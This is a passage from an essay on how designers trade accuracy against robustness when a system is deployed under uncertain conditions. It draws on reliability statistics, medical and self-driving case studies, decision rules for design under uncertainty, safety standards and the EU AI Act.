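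Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic and argue that causal reasoning resolves the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They say that a model trained for accuracy uses any cue that predicts the answer in the training data, while a robust model must ignore cues that change between environments. A designer who knows the causes can tell which cues to keep. But this resolves the conflict mainly by changing the goal from accuracy under training conditions to accuracy after those conditions change. A designer who wants both still has to give up the 10 points that the shortcut added in training. The tests by Nastl and Hardt also suggest that, so far, designers often can't identify the stable features using expert knowledge alone.

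### The price of robust training

In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy a classification tree loses when it is designed for a shift that doesn't happen. A classification tree sorts people or objects using a short series of yes-or-no questions. Social workers use such models with survey data, where rewording a question can change the answers. The robust method chooses the tree that is most accurate under worst-case changes to the training data, up to a fixed limit.

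Justin and colleagues tested decision trees on 12 public datasets, creating 5,000 altered versions of the test data for each setting. On the altered data, robust trees had up to 12.48 percentage points higher worst-case accuracy than ordinary trees and up to 4.85 points higher average accuracy. The gains were similar when the changes differed somewhat from those the robust trees were designed for. On unaltered data, robust trees with the settings that worked best under shift were 5 to 10 points less accurate on average than ordinary trees.

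If a robust tree loses 5 points of accuracy in unchanged conditions and gains 4.85 in changed ones, its average accuracy is higher only if conditions have changed at least half the time. This comparison is rough, because 4.85 is the largest gain and 5 is the low end of the average loss. Still, the main reason to choose these trees is probably their better worst-case accuracy.

Some of the accuracy lost in making trees robust may be avoidable. Finding the best robust tree is computationally hard, and Justin and colleagues stopped each search after two hours. At one of the recommended settings, 32 of 192 searches were still far from a proven optimum, so better trees may exist.

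Larger budgets also made the trees simpler. The median tree used four questions at the smallest budgets and two or three at the recommended ones. At the largest budget it used none and made the same prediction for everyone, so changes in the survey could not affect it.

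## How much can be known about performance in the wild before deployment?

A robust classification tree is worth its cost only if conditions change in roughly the way its designer prepared for, and before the tree is in use the designer can only guess at that. The worry about limited knowledge that Recht raised with Beyer can be spelled out as an argument:

1. Tests measure how a system behaves in conditions that its designers sampled.
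2. Use brings other conditions, which the designers neither chose nor fully know.
3. Behaviour in the sampled conditions doesn't settle behaviour in the others.
4. So designers can't read either performance or robustness in use from the test results.

Here, a robust system is one that doesn't fail badly in any condition it is likely to meet.

The third step is true, but it shows only that test results don't settle how a system will perform in use, not that they provide no evidence about it. When Recht's group rebuilt two famous test sets, accuracy fell, but the old scores still predicted the new ones well. Test results are sometimes good evidence about performance in use, provided that the new conditions resemble the old ones in whatever matters to the system. The argument also overlooks that, even if conditions never changed, a test of practical length could miss the rare failures that do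 the most harm.

### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of 10,000 test examples, drawn at random and kept out of its training. We can then be 95 percent confident that its accuracy on further examples from the same source is within about 0.6 percentage points of 90 percent. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about the model's overall performance on future data of the same kind. The contract covers only average performance, and it no longer holds if the source changes.

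A test without any failures also has a limited meaning. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If a system fails independently on each trial with a small probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is about *e*^(−*np*). This chance drops to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. A failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore produce at least one failure in *n* trials at least 95 percent of the time, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper limit on the rate and call this the rule of three. A delivery robot that completes 300 trips without a collision may still collide as often as once in 100 trips. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, it needs 3,000 trips without a collision.

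Independence matters as much here as it did for the coin tosses. Three hundred trips on one sunny afternoon are closer to a single test of performance on sunny afternoons than to three hundred independent tests.

### Failures too rare to test for

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that critical software almost never fails. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

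By the rule of three, a single copy of the software would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the odds for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and reaching an even chance of a billion more would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

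Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests become weaker evidence of how the repaired system will perform. Retraining a learned model must weaken earlier evidence in the same way.

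A good track record isn't enough evidence either. If a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a 92 percent chance of being reliable enough, which is a long way from one failure in a billion hours. A feasible test can leave an observer nearly certain of such reliability only if the observer was nearly certain beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software even though, by the standard's own account, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

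In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many test miles a fleet of self-driving cars would need to show three things about each rate with 95 percent confidence. The table gives the results.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
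|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The last row assumes a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The same hundred cars would need five centuries to detect it in the death rate. These are minimum figures because they treat the rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers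 can't prove the cars are safe through test driving alone before releasing them, at least for deaths and injuries.

### Models that tie in testing

D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, underspecification, which more test data of the same kind wouldn't help with. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

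Suppose a model predicts a temperature by giving weight *w* to one sensor and 1 − *w* to another. In training and testing the two sensors always agree, so every value of *w* gives the same predictions and score. After deployment the second sensor drifts by 10 degrees, and the model is wrong by 10(1 − *w*) degrees, which is zero if *w* is 1 and 10 degrees if *w* is 0. The designer could not have learned from the test data which value of *w* was better, and the model's value may have depended on small accidents of training.

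D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. They did the same when fine-tuning 30 copies of a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They then tested all the copies on ordinary pictures, artificially degraded ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

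| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (%) | Larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated pictures, the differences between copies of ResNet-50 were more than 20 times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. The larger network had a far better average score on every test, but its copies also diverged when conditions changed. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, whose pictures are closer to what a camera might capture than heavily pixelated ones are.

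The same pattern appeared in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random start of their final training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost equally trustworthy risk estimates on the four familiar types of camera, but one was clearly less trustworthy than the other on the new type. A hospital that bought one of them based on its test score would not have known that it might do worse on a new type of camera.

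Designers can address underspecification without giving up nominal performance, unlike the shortcuts described in the previous section. Skin-cancer software that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles loses some accuracy in testing if its designers remove those marks. But when several copies of a system score equally well in testing, designers can choose the one that holds up best in use without losing any nominal performance. To identify that copy, they need tests designed around the conditions of use.

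### Two medical systems in use

Hospitals have sometimes learned how well a model works only after installing it. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported and the 50 percent expected from guessing. At the alert level they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results, but a hospital relying on Epic's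 figures would have expected a much better tool.

In the laboratory, Google's eye-screening system was about as accurate as a specialist. In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms that were too bright. The system rejected pictures of poor quality, including 21 percent of the first 1,838. Some of those patients then had to travel to a specialist for no medical reason. Rejecting doubtful pictures is cautious and robust, but here it reduced performance in a way that testing accuracy on good pictures couldn't have revealed.

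### Simulation

Engineers can easily produce rare events in a simulator. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in 936 hours of simulated traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. That gap is so large that the software is probably less safe than a human driver even if the simulator is quite inaccurate. A finding that a car was 20 percent safer than people would be much harder to trust, because it would depend on how closely the simulated drivers matched real ones. The test also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so it couldn't reveal failures of perception.

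Robot designers also train controllers in simulators. They rarely know exactly how heavy a load will be or how slippery a floor is, so they draw these values at random for each simulated run and train a controller that does well over the whole range. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, points out that this continues work from the 1960s and still requires someone to decide how often each value occurs. Nobody really knows the right distribution for the friction of a floor. Designers can instead have the simulator search for the values on which the robot performs worst, but this moves them from average-case towards worst-case design, which brings the conservative behaviour that made robust control unpopular.

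Recht's larger objection is that no one knows how accurate a simulator has to be. More detail doesn't always help. He mentions a driving study in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one. But a model needs to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually can't identify those places beforehand.

A standard kind of example from control shows that a small detail can determine whether a system is stable. One machine responds to a command with a lag of one second and has a gain of 100. A second machine is identical except for two further lags of 25 milliseconds each, perhaps from a motor and a sensor. Given the same single command without feedback, their responses never differ by more than about 5 percent of the final value. When feedback subtracts the whole output from the command, the first machine settles almost at once, while the second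 oscillates more and more violently. A simulator that left out the two short lags would closely match the second machine's response without feedback but fail to predict its instability with feedback.

Data from the real robot may not fill the gap, because an expensive robot always runs with its basic controllers switched on. Consider two possible robots, where *x* is an error and *u* the correction:

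- robot A: next *x* = 1.5*x* + 1.4*u*;
- robot B: next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.4*u*.

If the controller always sets *u* = −*x*, both robots' errors shrink to a tenth of their previous size at every step, so an engineer cannot tell the robots apart however much data is collected. Under a gentler controller, *u* = −0.3*x*, robot B's error still shrinks to 38 percent of its previous size at each step, but robot A's grows by 8 percent. The engineer could distinguish them by deliberately varying the corrections, at some risk to the robot.

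The example is also reassuring in one way, as Recht explains in *Small World Models*. Under the original controller it didn't matter which robot the engineer had, because feedback corrected the error in the model. He doubts that most small robotics projects need sophisticated robust control, though he thinks complex aerospace systems do. He thinks they all need a model that includes the delays and disturbances the machine will encounter, and robotics students tell him that time spent on this helps enormously.

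### Errors that combine

Testing one uncertainty at a time can also mislead. In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht's system with two coupled loops tolerated a common gain error of 2 but a coupled error of only 0.004. A small calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let *T* be the matrix that describes how the closed loops respond to signals in the two channels, and let Δ be the modelling error. The system reaches the edge of instability when the matrix *I* + Δ*T* has no inverse, which happens when its determinant is zero. One matrix that fits Recht's figures has

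- first row: 0.5 and 250;
- second row: 0 and 0.5.

Both its eigenvalues are ½. Its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, is about 250. If the error multiplies both channels by the same number *δ*, the determinant is (1 + *δ*/2)², which is zero only at *δ* = −2. If each channel has its own error, the determinant is (1 + *δ*₁/2)(1 + *δ*₂/2), which is zero only when *δ*₁ or *δ*₂ is −2.

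If a fraction *e* of the first channel leaks into the second, the determinant becomes 1 + 250*e*, which is zero at *e* = −0.004. The 250 means that the second channel drives the first very strongly. This is harmless when the first channel has no effect on the second, but a leak of 0.4 percent creates a feedback loop whose gain has magnitude 250 × 0.004 = 1.

An engineer who varied the gain of each channel, separately or together, in a million simulated runs would conclude that the system was very robust, because none of the runs would contain a leak. The structured singular value, which John Doyle introduced, shows how robustness depends on which errors are considered. For any stated family of errors, it is one divided by the size of the smallest error in the family that makes the loop unstable. Here it is 0.5 for separate gain errors and about 250 once any leak is possible. Engineers can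 compute or bound it for linear systems, but there is no general equivalent for a neural network that drives a car in traffic.

### What robotaxis have shown

Littlewood and Strigini noted that some products with complex software have excellent records, and that people know this because very many copies have been used. Similarly, the best reply to Recht's argument is that deployment provides knowledge that testing can't, as it has since 2015 for the example that worried him most.

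*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study submitted to a journal, compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The taxis covered about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel from 2021 to 2024. None of those miles were on freeways, so the researchers left freeways out of the human figures too. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table compares the number of these crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance.

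| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for people | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | – |

The first two rows are strong evidence of better average performance. Even if seven more Waymo crashes with unknown injuries had all hurt someone, the injury rate would have been about 72 percent below the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who are Waymo's own researchers, also found lower crash rates over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles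 at intersections. Insurance claims provide further evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers.

The last two rows of the table are based on too few crashes to give precise estimates. With three cyclist crashes, the true rate could be well under half the human rate or more than three times it. There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, and cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate on those roads. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent above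 the human rate, but this estimate is based on two crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

More miles have since narrowed some of these gaps. Waymo reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than for human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. That is 56 fewer crashes, which implies about 9 where human drivers would have had 65. If the human benchmark is right, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 74 to 94 percent. According to Quartz (2026), crashes with serious or fatal injuries were down by 94 percent over 220 million miles. For deaths alone, the total mileage is only now reaching the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock set as a minimum, which assumes no deaths.

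These intervals account only for chance, not for differences between the roads Waymo and human drivers use. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because they didn't have mileage for each type of road. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people in them to injure. The intervals also treat crashes as independent, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, and a faulty update or a power cut that turns off a whole city's traffic lights would affect many cars at once. The record so far is therefore better evidence about average performance than about the worst case.

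The result also does not automatically extend to other cities or companies, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. IIHS (2026), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, quotes the institute's president as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale". Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo's crash rate with the human one, because other companies publish little or no mileage. In 2024, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Chen and Shladover compared crash rates for driverless Cruise cars, Waymo cars and Uber drivers, but only within San Francisco. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes every company that files federal reports, but it does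 not use mileage, so it can compare only the mix of crash types.

### Designing and releasing with limited knowledge

Engineers can match the safety margin to their uncertainty about the system. Dean's (2021) thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, does this for linear systems with unknown behaviour. The designer runs the system, fits a model to the data, calculates how wrong the model could be, and then designs a controller that is safe for every system within that error. Dean proves that the controller is safe and limits how much worse it performs than one designed with perfect knowledge of the system. More data reduce the possible error, so the designer needs less margin and gives up less performance. Some of the conflict between robustness and performance therefore comes from ignorance of the system, and measurement reduces it. The proof doesn't extend to city traffic,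 where no one can list the possible errors.

When a system can't be proven safe before deployment, the size of each release becomes a safety decision. After *n* trips without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate. The expected number of failures is then at most 3 if the next stage is another *n* trips, and at most 30 if it is ten times as many. Both figures assume that the new trips resemble the old ones, so the count of trips should restart, at least in part, when the system enters a new city or its first winter with snow. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach in 2016, with pilot studies before widespread use and regulations that authorities revise as evidence arrives.

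Monitoring has similar limits. If a software update doubled Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes, 10 million miles would bring about 26 crashes instead of 13, a large enough increase to notice. Waymo took about three months to drive that far in 2024 and less than three weeks in the first half of 2026. At the human rate of fatal crashes, it would drive about 590 million miles before having 13, which would take three years at the 2026 pace. Outsiders can make these calculations only if they know the mileage, which no national rule in the United States requires companies to report. Teoh and colleagues also had to reduce 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 incidents and read the descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

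None of this shows that a designer should prefer the more cautious of two systems. The cautious system's behaviour in the wild is also unknown until someone measures it, as the rejected eye photographs in Thailand showed. Waiting for proof also harms people if the new system is safer than the people it would replace. Kalra and Paddock consider this mistake alongside the more obvious one of releasing a dangerous car. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would do.

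## How do the stakes of an error change the best design?

Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of the software that steers its delivery robots. Conditions are normal on 99 percent of trips, and the pavement is icy on the other 1 percent. Design A makes an error on 1 percent of normal trips and 40 percent of icy ones. Design B makes an error on 3 percent of normal trips and 5 percent of icy ones. If robustness means a good result in the worst conditions, B is the robust design, while A has the better nominal performance. Over a million trips, the errors add up as follows.

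| Design | Errors in normal conditions | Errors on ice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 4,000 | 13,900 |
| B | 29,700 | 500 | 30,200 |

If all errors are equally harmful, A is better, with an error rate of 1.39 percent against 3.02 percent. But an error on a normal day might only make a parcel late, while an error on ice might knock someone over. Choosing B over A avoids 3,500 errors on ice and adds 19,800 in normal conditions. B is the better choice if an error on ice is more than 19,800/3,500, or about 5.7, times as harmful as one in normal conditions.

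More generally, let *q* be the share of trips in abnormal conditions and *c* the cost of an abnormal error divided by that of a normal one. B is better when

*c* × *q*/(1 − *q*) > 0.02/0.35 ≈ 0.057.

The 0.02 is A's advantage in normal conditions and the 0.35 is B's advantage on ice. Because *c* multiplies the odds of ice, making an accident ten times as harmful has the same effect on the choice as making the odds of ice ten times as high.

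### When nobody knows how often conditions are abnormal

The company may not know how often its robots will meet ice. The table shows how common ice has to be before B is the better design. The last column uses the rule of three to calculate how many trips without ice the company needs to be 95 percent confident that ice is rarer than that.

| Cost ratio | B is better if ice occurs more than once in | Ice-free trips needed to rule this out |
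|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 trips | 56 |
| 10 | 176 trips | 530 |
| 100 | 1,751 trips | 5,250 |
| 1,000 | 17,501 trips | 52,500 |

Each tenfold rise in the stakes multiplies the evidence needed to justify A by ten, and trips in summer don't count towards it.

The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. If the company chooses B and no trips are icy, the extra cost per 100 trips is two normal errors, whatever an accident would have cost. If it chooses A and 1 percent of trips are icy, the extra cost per 100 trips is 33 normal errors at a cost ratio of 100, and 348 at a ratio of 1,000. Higher stakes therefore make it more costly not to know how often trips are icy. The company must either collect more evidence or accept B's extra errors on normal days.

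### Worst case and regret

Suppose the cost ratio is 100 and the robots have made 3,000 varied trips without meeting ice. By the rule of three, ice probably affects no more than one trip in 1,000. The table gives each design's cost per 1,000 trips, counting a normal error as 1. Regret is how much more a design costs than the best design for that frequency of ice.

| Frequency of ice | Cost of A | Cost of B | Regret for A | Regret for B |
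|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 30 | 32.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |

A designer who wants the best worst case compares only the last row and chooses B. B guarantees a cost of at most 35 but gives up 20 if there is never any ice. The choice also depends entirely on the upper limit, which here comes from a statistical rule of thumb.

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, instead minimises the largest possible regret. That is 15 for A and 20 for B, so the designer chooses A. The designer gives up B's lower guaranteed cost, but A never costs more than 15 above the best choice. A designer who thinks every frequency in the range is equally likely would also choose A, since its average cost is 30, compared with 32.5 for B.

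An odd weakness of minimax regret is that adding a design nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. If ice may occur as often as once in 800 trips, A's largest regret is 24 and B's is 20, so the designer prefers B. A third design that errs on only 0.5 percent of normal trips but on 90 percent of icy ones has a largest regret of 81, so nobody would choose it. But because it is better than B in normal conditions, adding it raises B's largest regret to 25, and the designer now prefers A.

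### Counting only the worst outcomes

Another option is to average the loss over only the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk in finance. Suppose again that 1 percent of trips are icy, and that an error on ice counts as a loss of 5 and any other error as a loss of 1. Averaged over all trips, A is slightly better. Over the worst 1 percent of trips, A's average loss is 2.6 and B's is only 1.2, because errors on ice make up 40 percent of A's worst trips and 5 percent of B's. Over the worst 5 percent, A is slightly better again, at 0.60 against 0.64.

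The designer therefore has to choose how large a tail to count, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. The rule also leaves out everything outside the tail. And it relies on little data, since only 100 of 10,000 trips fall in the worst 1 percent.

### Distributionally robust optimisation and robust satisficing

The tail average over the worst 1 percent of trips is also the highest average loss over all trips that an opponent could cause by making some trips up to 100 times as common. Minimising it is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the designer starts with the conditions seen in the data, allows for every change up to some size *r*, and chooses the design with the lowest average loss under the worst change. The robust classification trees of Justin and colleagues are another example. The designer gives up performance to protect against the whole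 range of changes, even if nothing changes, and has no guarantee if the change is larger than *r*.

Robust satisficing takes its name from "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. The designer sets an acceptable loss under familiar conditions, then looks for the design whose loss rises most slowly above that level as conditions change. The designer doesn't set a limit on how far conditions may change.

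In the robot example, with a cost ratio of 100 and no ice in the data, each icy trip per 1,000 raises A's cost by about 40 and B's by about 5. A designer who accepts a cost of at most 20 in normal conditions has to choose A, because B's cost there is 30. A designer willing to accept 30 can choose B, trading some performance in normal conditions for a cost that rises an eighth as fast as A's when icy trips become more common.

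Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared the two methods for learning systems. They proved upper limits on the extra error a model makes after conditions change. Let *d* be the size of the change and *L* the fastest rate at which the loss can grow with it. Leaving out terms that don't depend on how cautious the designer is, and assuming that *d* is larger than *r*, the limits are:

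- ordinary training: *L* × *d*;
- distributionally robust optimisation: *L* × (*d* − *r*) + a penalty that grows with *r*;
- robust satisficing: *k* × *d* + a penalty that grows with the accepted cost.

The rate *k* is smaller than *L*, and it falls as the designer accepts worse performance. Distributionally robust optimisation in effect shortens the distance by *r*, while robust satisficing reduces the harm per unit of distance from *L* to *k*. If *L* is 10, *k* is 4 and *r* is 3, and we leave out the penalties, a change in conditions of 4 gives a limit of 10 for distributionally robust optimisation and 16 for robust satisficing. A change of 8, more than twice what the designer prepared for, gives limits of 50 and 32.

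Li and colleagues similarly find that distributionally robust optimisation does better when the designer knows how large the change will be but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. In their simulation of a supply network facing higher demand than in its past data, robust satisficing led to lower costs when stock was cheap to order in advance and the designer had greatly underestimated the rise in demand. This advantage shrank as ordering in advance became more expensive, and it eventually reversed when the designer had overestimated the rise.

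These are upper limits, so a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that a method will do better in a given case. Li and colleagues also point out that reliable learning is generally impossible when the designer knows nothing about how conditions will change, so someone has to specify at least the direction or size of the change.

### Info-gap theory

Ben-Haim also recommends satisficing. His info-gap theory sets no limit on how wrong the designer's best estimate may be, so there is no worst case to plan for. The designer sets a requirement and chooses the design that meets it with the largest margin for error.

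Suppose the company's best estimate is that there will be no ice, and it can accept a cost of 50 per 1,000 trips. A meets this requirement if ice affects no more than one trip in 1,000, and B meets it if ice affects no more than one in 250. If the company can accept only 30, A can tolerate ice on one trip in 2,000 and B can tolerate none. B has the larger margin whenever the acceptable cost is above about 33. A, which performs better if the estimate is right, can therefore have either the larger or the smaller margin, depending on the cost the company can accept. Ben-Haim's beam did not involve this kind of trade-off between two designs. In another of his examples, the control of a vibrating machine, accepting performance slightly below the optimum gives quite a large margin.

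An info-gap margin does not limit the cost of errors beyond it, whereas robust satisficing limits how fast the cost grows at any distance from the estimate. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued that info-gap theory is just worst-case analysis near an estimate, and therefore unsuitable when the estimate may be badly wrong. Ben-Haim would answer that he sets no bound on the error. But the company's estimate still matters a great deal. A margin of one icy trip in 250 won't help in a city where the pavements freeze every winter, and it looks large only because the company assumed at the start that there would be no ice.

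The philosopher Amanda Askell defends a similar preference in the essay *Robustly tolerable beats precariously great*, favoring options that stay acceptable when things go wrong over ones that are excellent only while things go right. B is close to the first kind and A to the second. The preference makes sense when a failure is very harmful or irreversible. It is too strong as a general rule for engineers, because B makes more than twice as many errors as A and is therefore the worse choice when all errors are equally harmful.

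### How safety standards set the exchange rate

Engineers in established fields rarely have to decide for themselves how much worse one failure is than another, because regulators and standards have done so in advance. Civil aviation rules sort failures of aircraft systems by severity and limit how often each may happen per flight hour:

- major, such as a heavy increase in the crew's workload: once in 100,000 hours;
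- hazardous, such as a failure that kills or seriously injures a few people on board: once in 10 million hours;
- catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft: once in a billion hours.

Each step up in severity requires failures to be 100 times rarer. A designer who uses the full allowance at each level in effect treats a catastrophic failure as 100 times as bad as a hazardous one. If the same ratio held between the robots' two kinds of error, the company would need B unless fewer than one trip in 1,751 involved ice.

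Regulators derived the last figure from accident records rather than from a value placed on lives. Serious accidents from operational and technical causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators allowed new designs the same rate of accidents from system failures, one per 10 million hours, and divided it among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures, which gives one per billion hours for each. The figure therefore reflects a risk that passengers already accepted.

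Littlewood and Strigini showed that no feasible test can demonstrate such a low failure rate, so the rules don't rely on the number alone. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They don't assign software a failure rate, but instead require its developers to follow a stricter process the more harm the software could do.

Industrial machinery and chemical plants often follow IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a safety function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve, may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Suppose pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once every 10 years, and the owner will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. The valve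 may fail once in 500 demands, which is level 2. If an explosion would do ten times as much harm and the owner accepts one only every 50,000 years, the valve needs level 3. On this scale, a robot that makes errors on 5 percent of icy trips would reach only level 1, and one that makes errors on 40 percent would not reach any level.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act has no such numbers. The full wording in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and accuracy, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers must also declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

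Taken alone, "as resilient as possible" would always favour B, even where A's extra accuracy mattered far more. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the two phrases together with other parts of the Act. In their view, "as resilient as possible" explains what "appropriate" means for robustness, but the provider must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and balance robustness against the other requirements. The Act also permits some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Against deliberate attacks, a system need only be "resilient", which they consider a slightly lower standard, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers than over their own faults.

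This interpretation avoids an absurd result but leaves the exchange rate to the provider. Nolte and colleagues add that providers often measure robustness as a fall in accuracy, so how robust a system looks may depend on the measure of accuracy. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching duties such as robustness to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. In the robot example, severity corresponds to the cost ratio and uncertainty to the unknown frequency of ice. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is still listed as a draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body.

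None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, and to their safety components. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

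The amendment also moves machinery to a separate regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements for it. Aircraft and cars already have their own rules, and whoever writes them need only take the Act's requirements into account. So Article 15 won't apply directly to the self-driving cars that worried Recht.

The stakes also determine which systems count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. This exception is sensible because a component built only for performance can still injure someone when it fails.

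### The cost of too much caution

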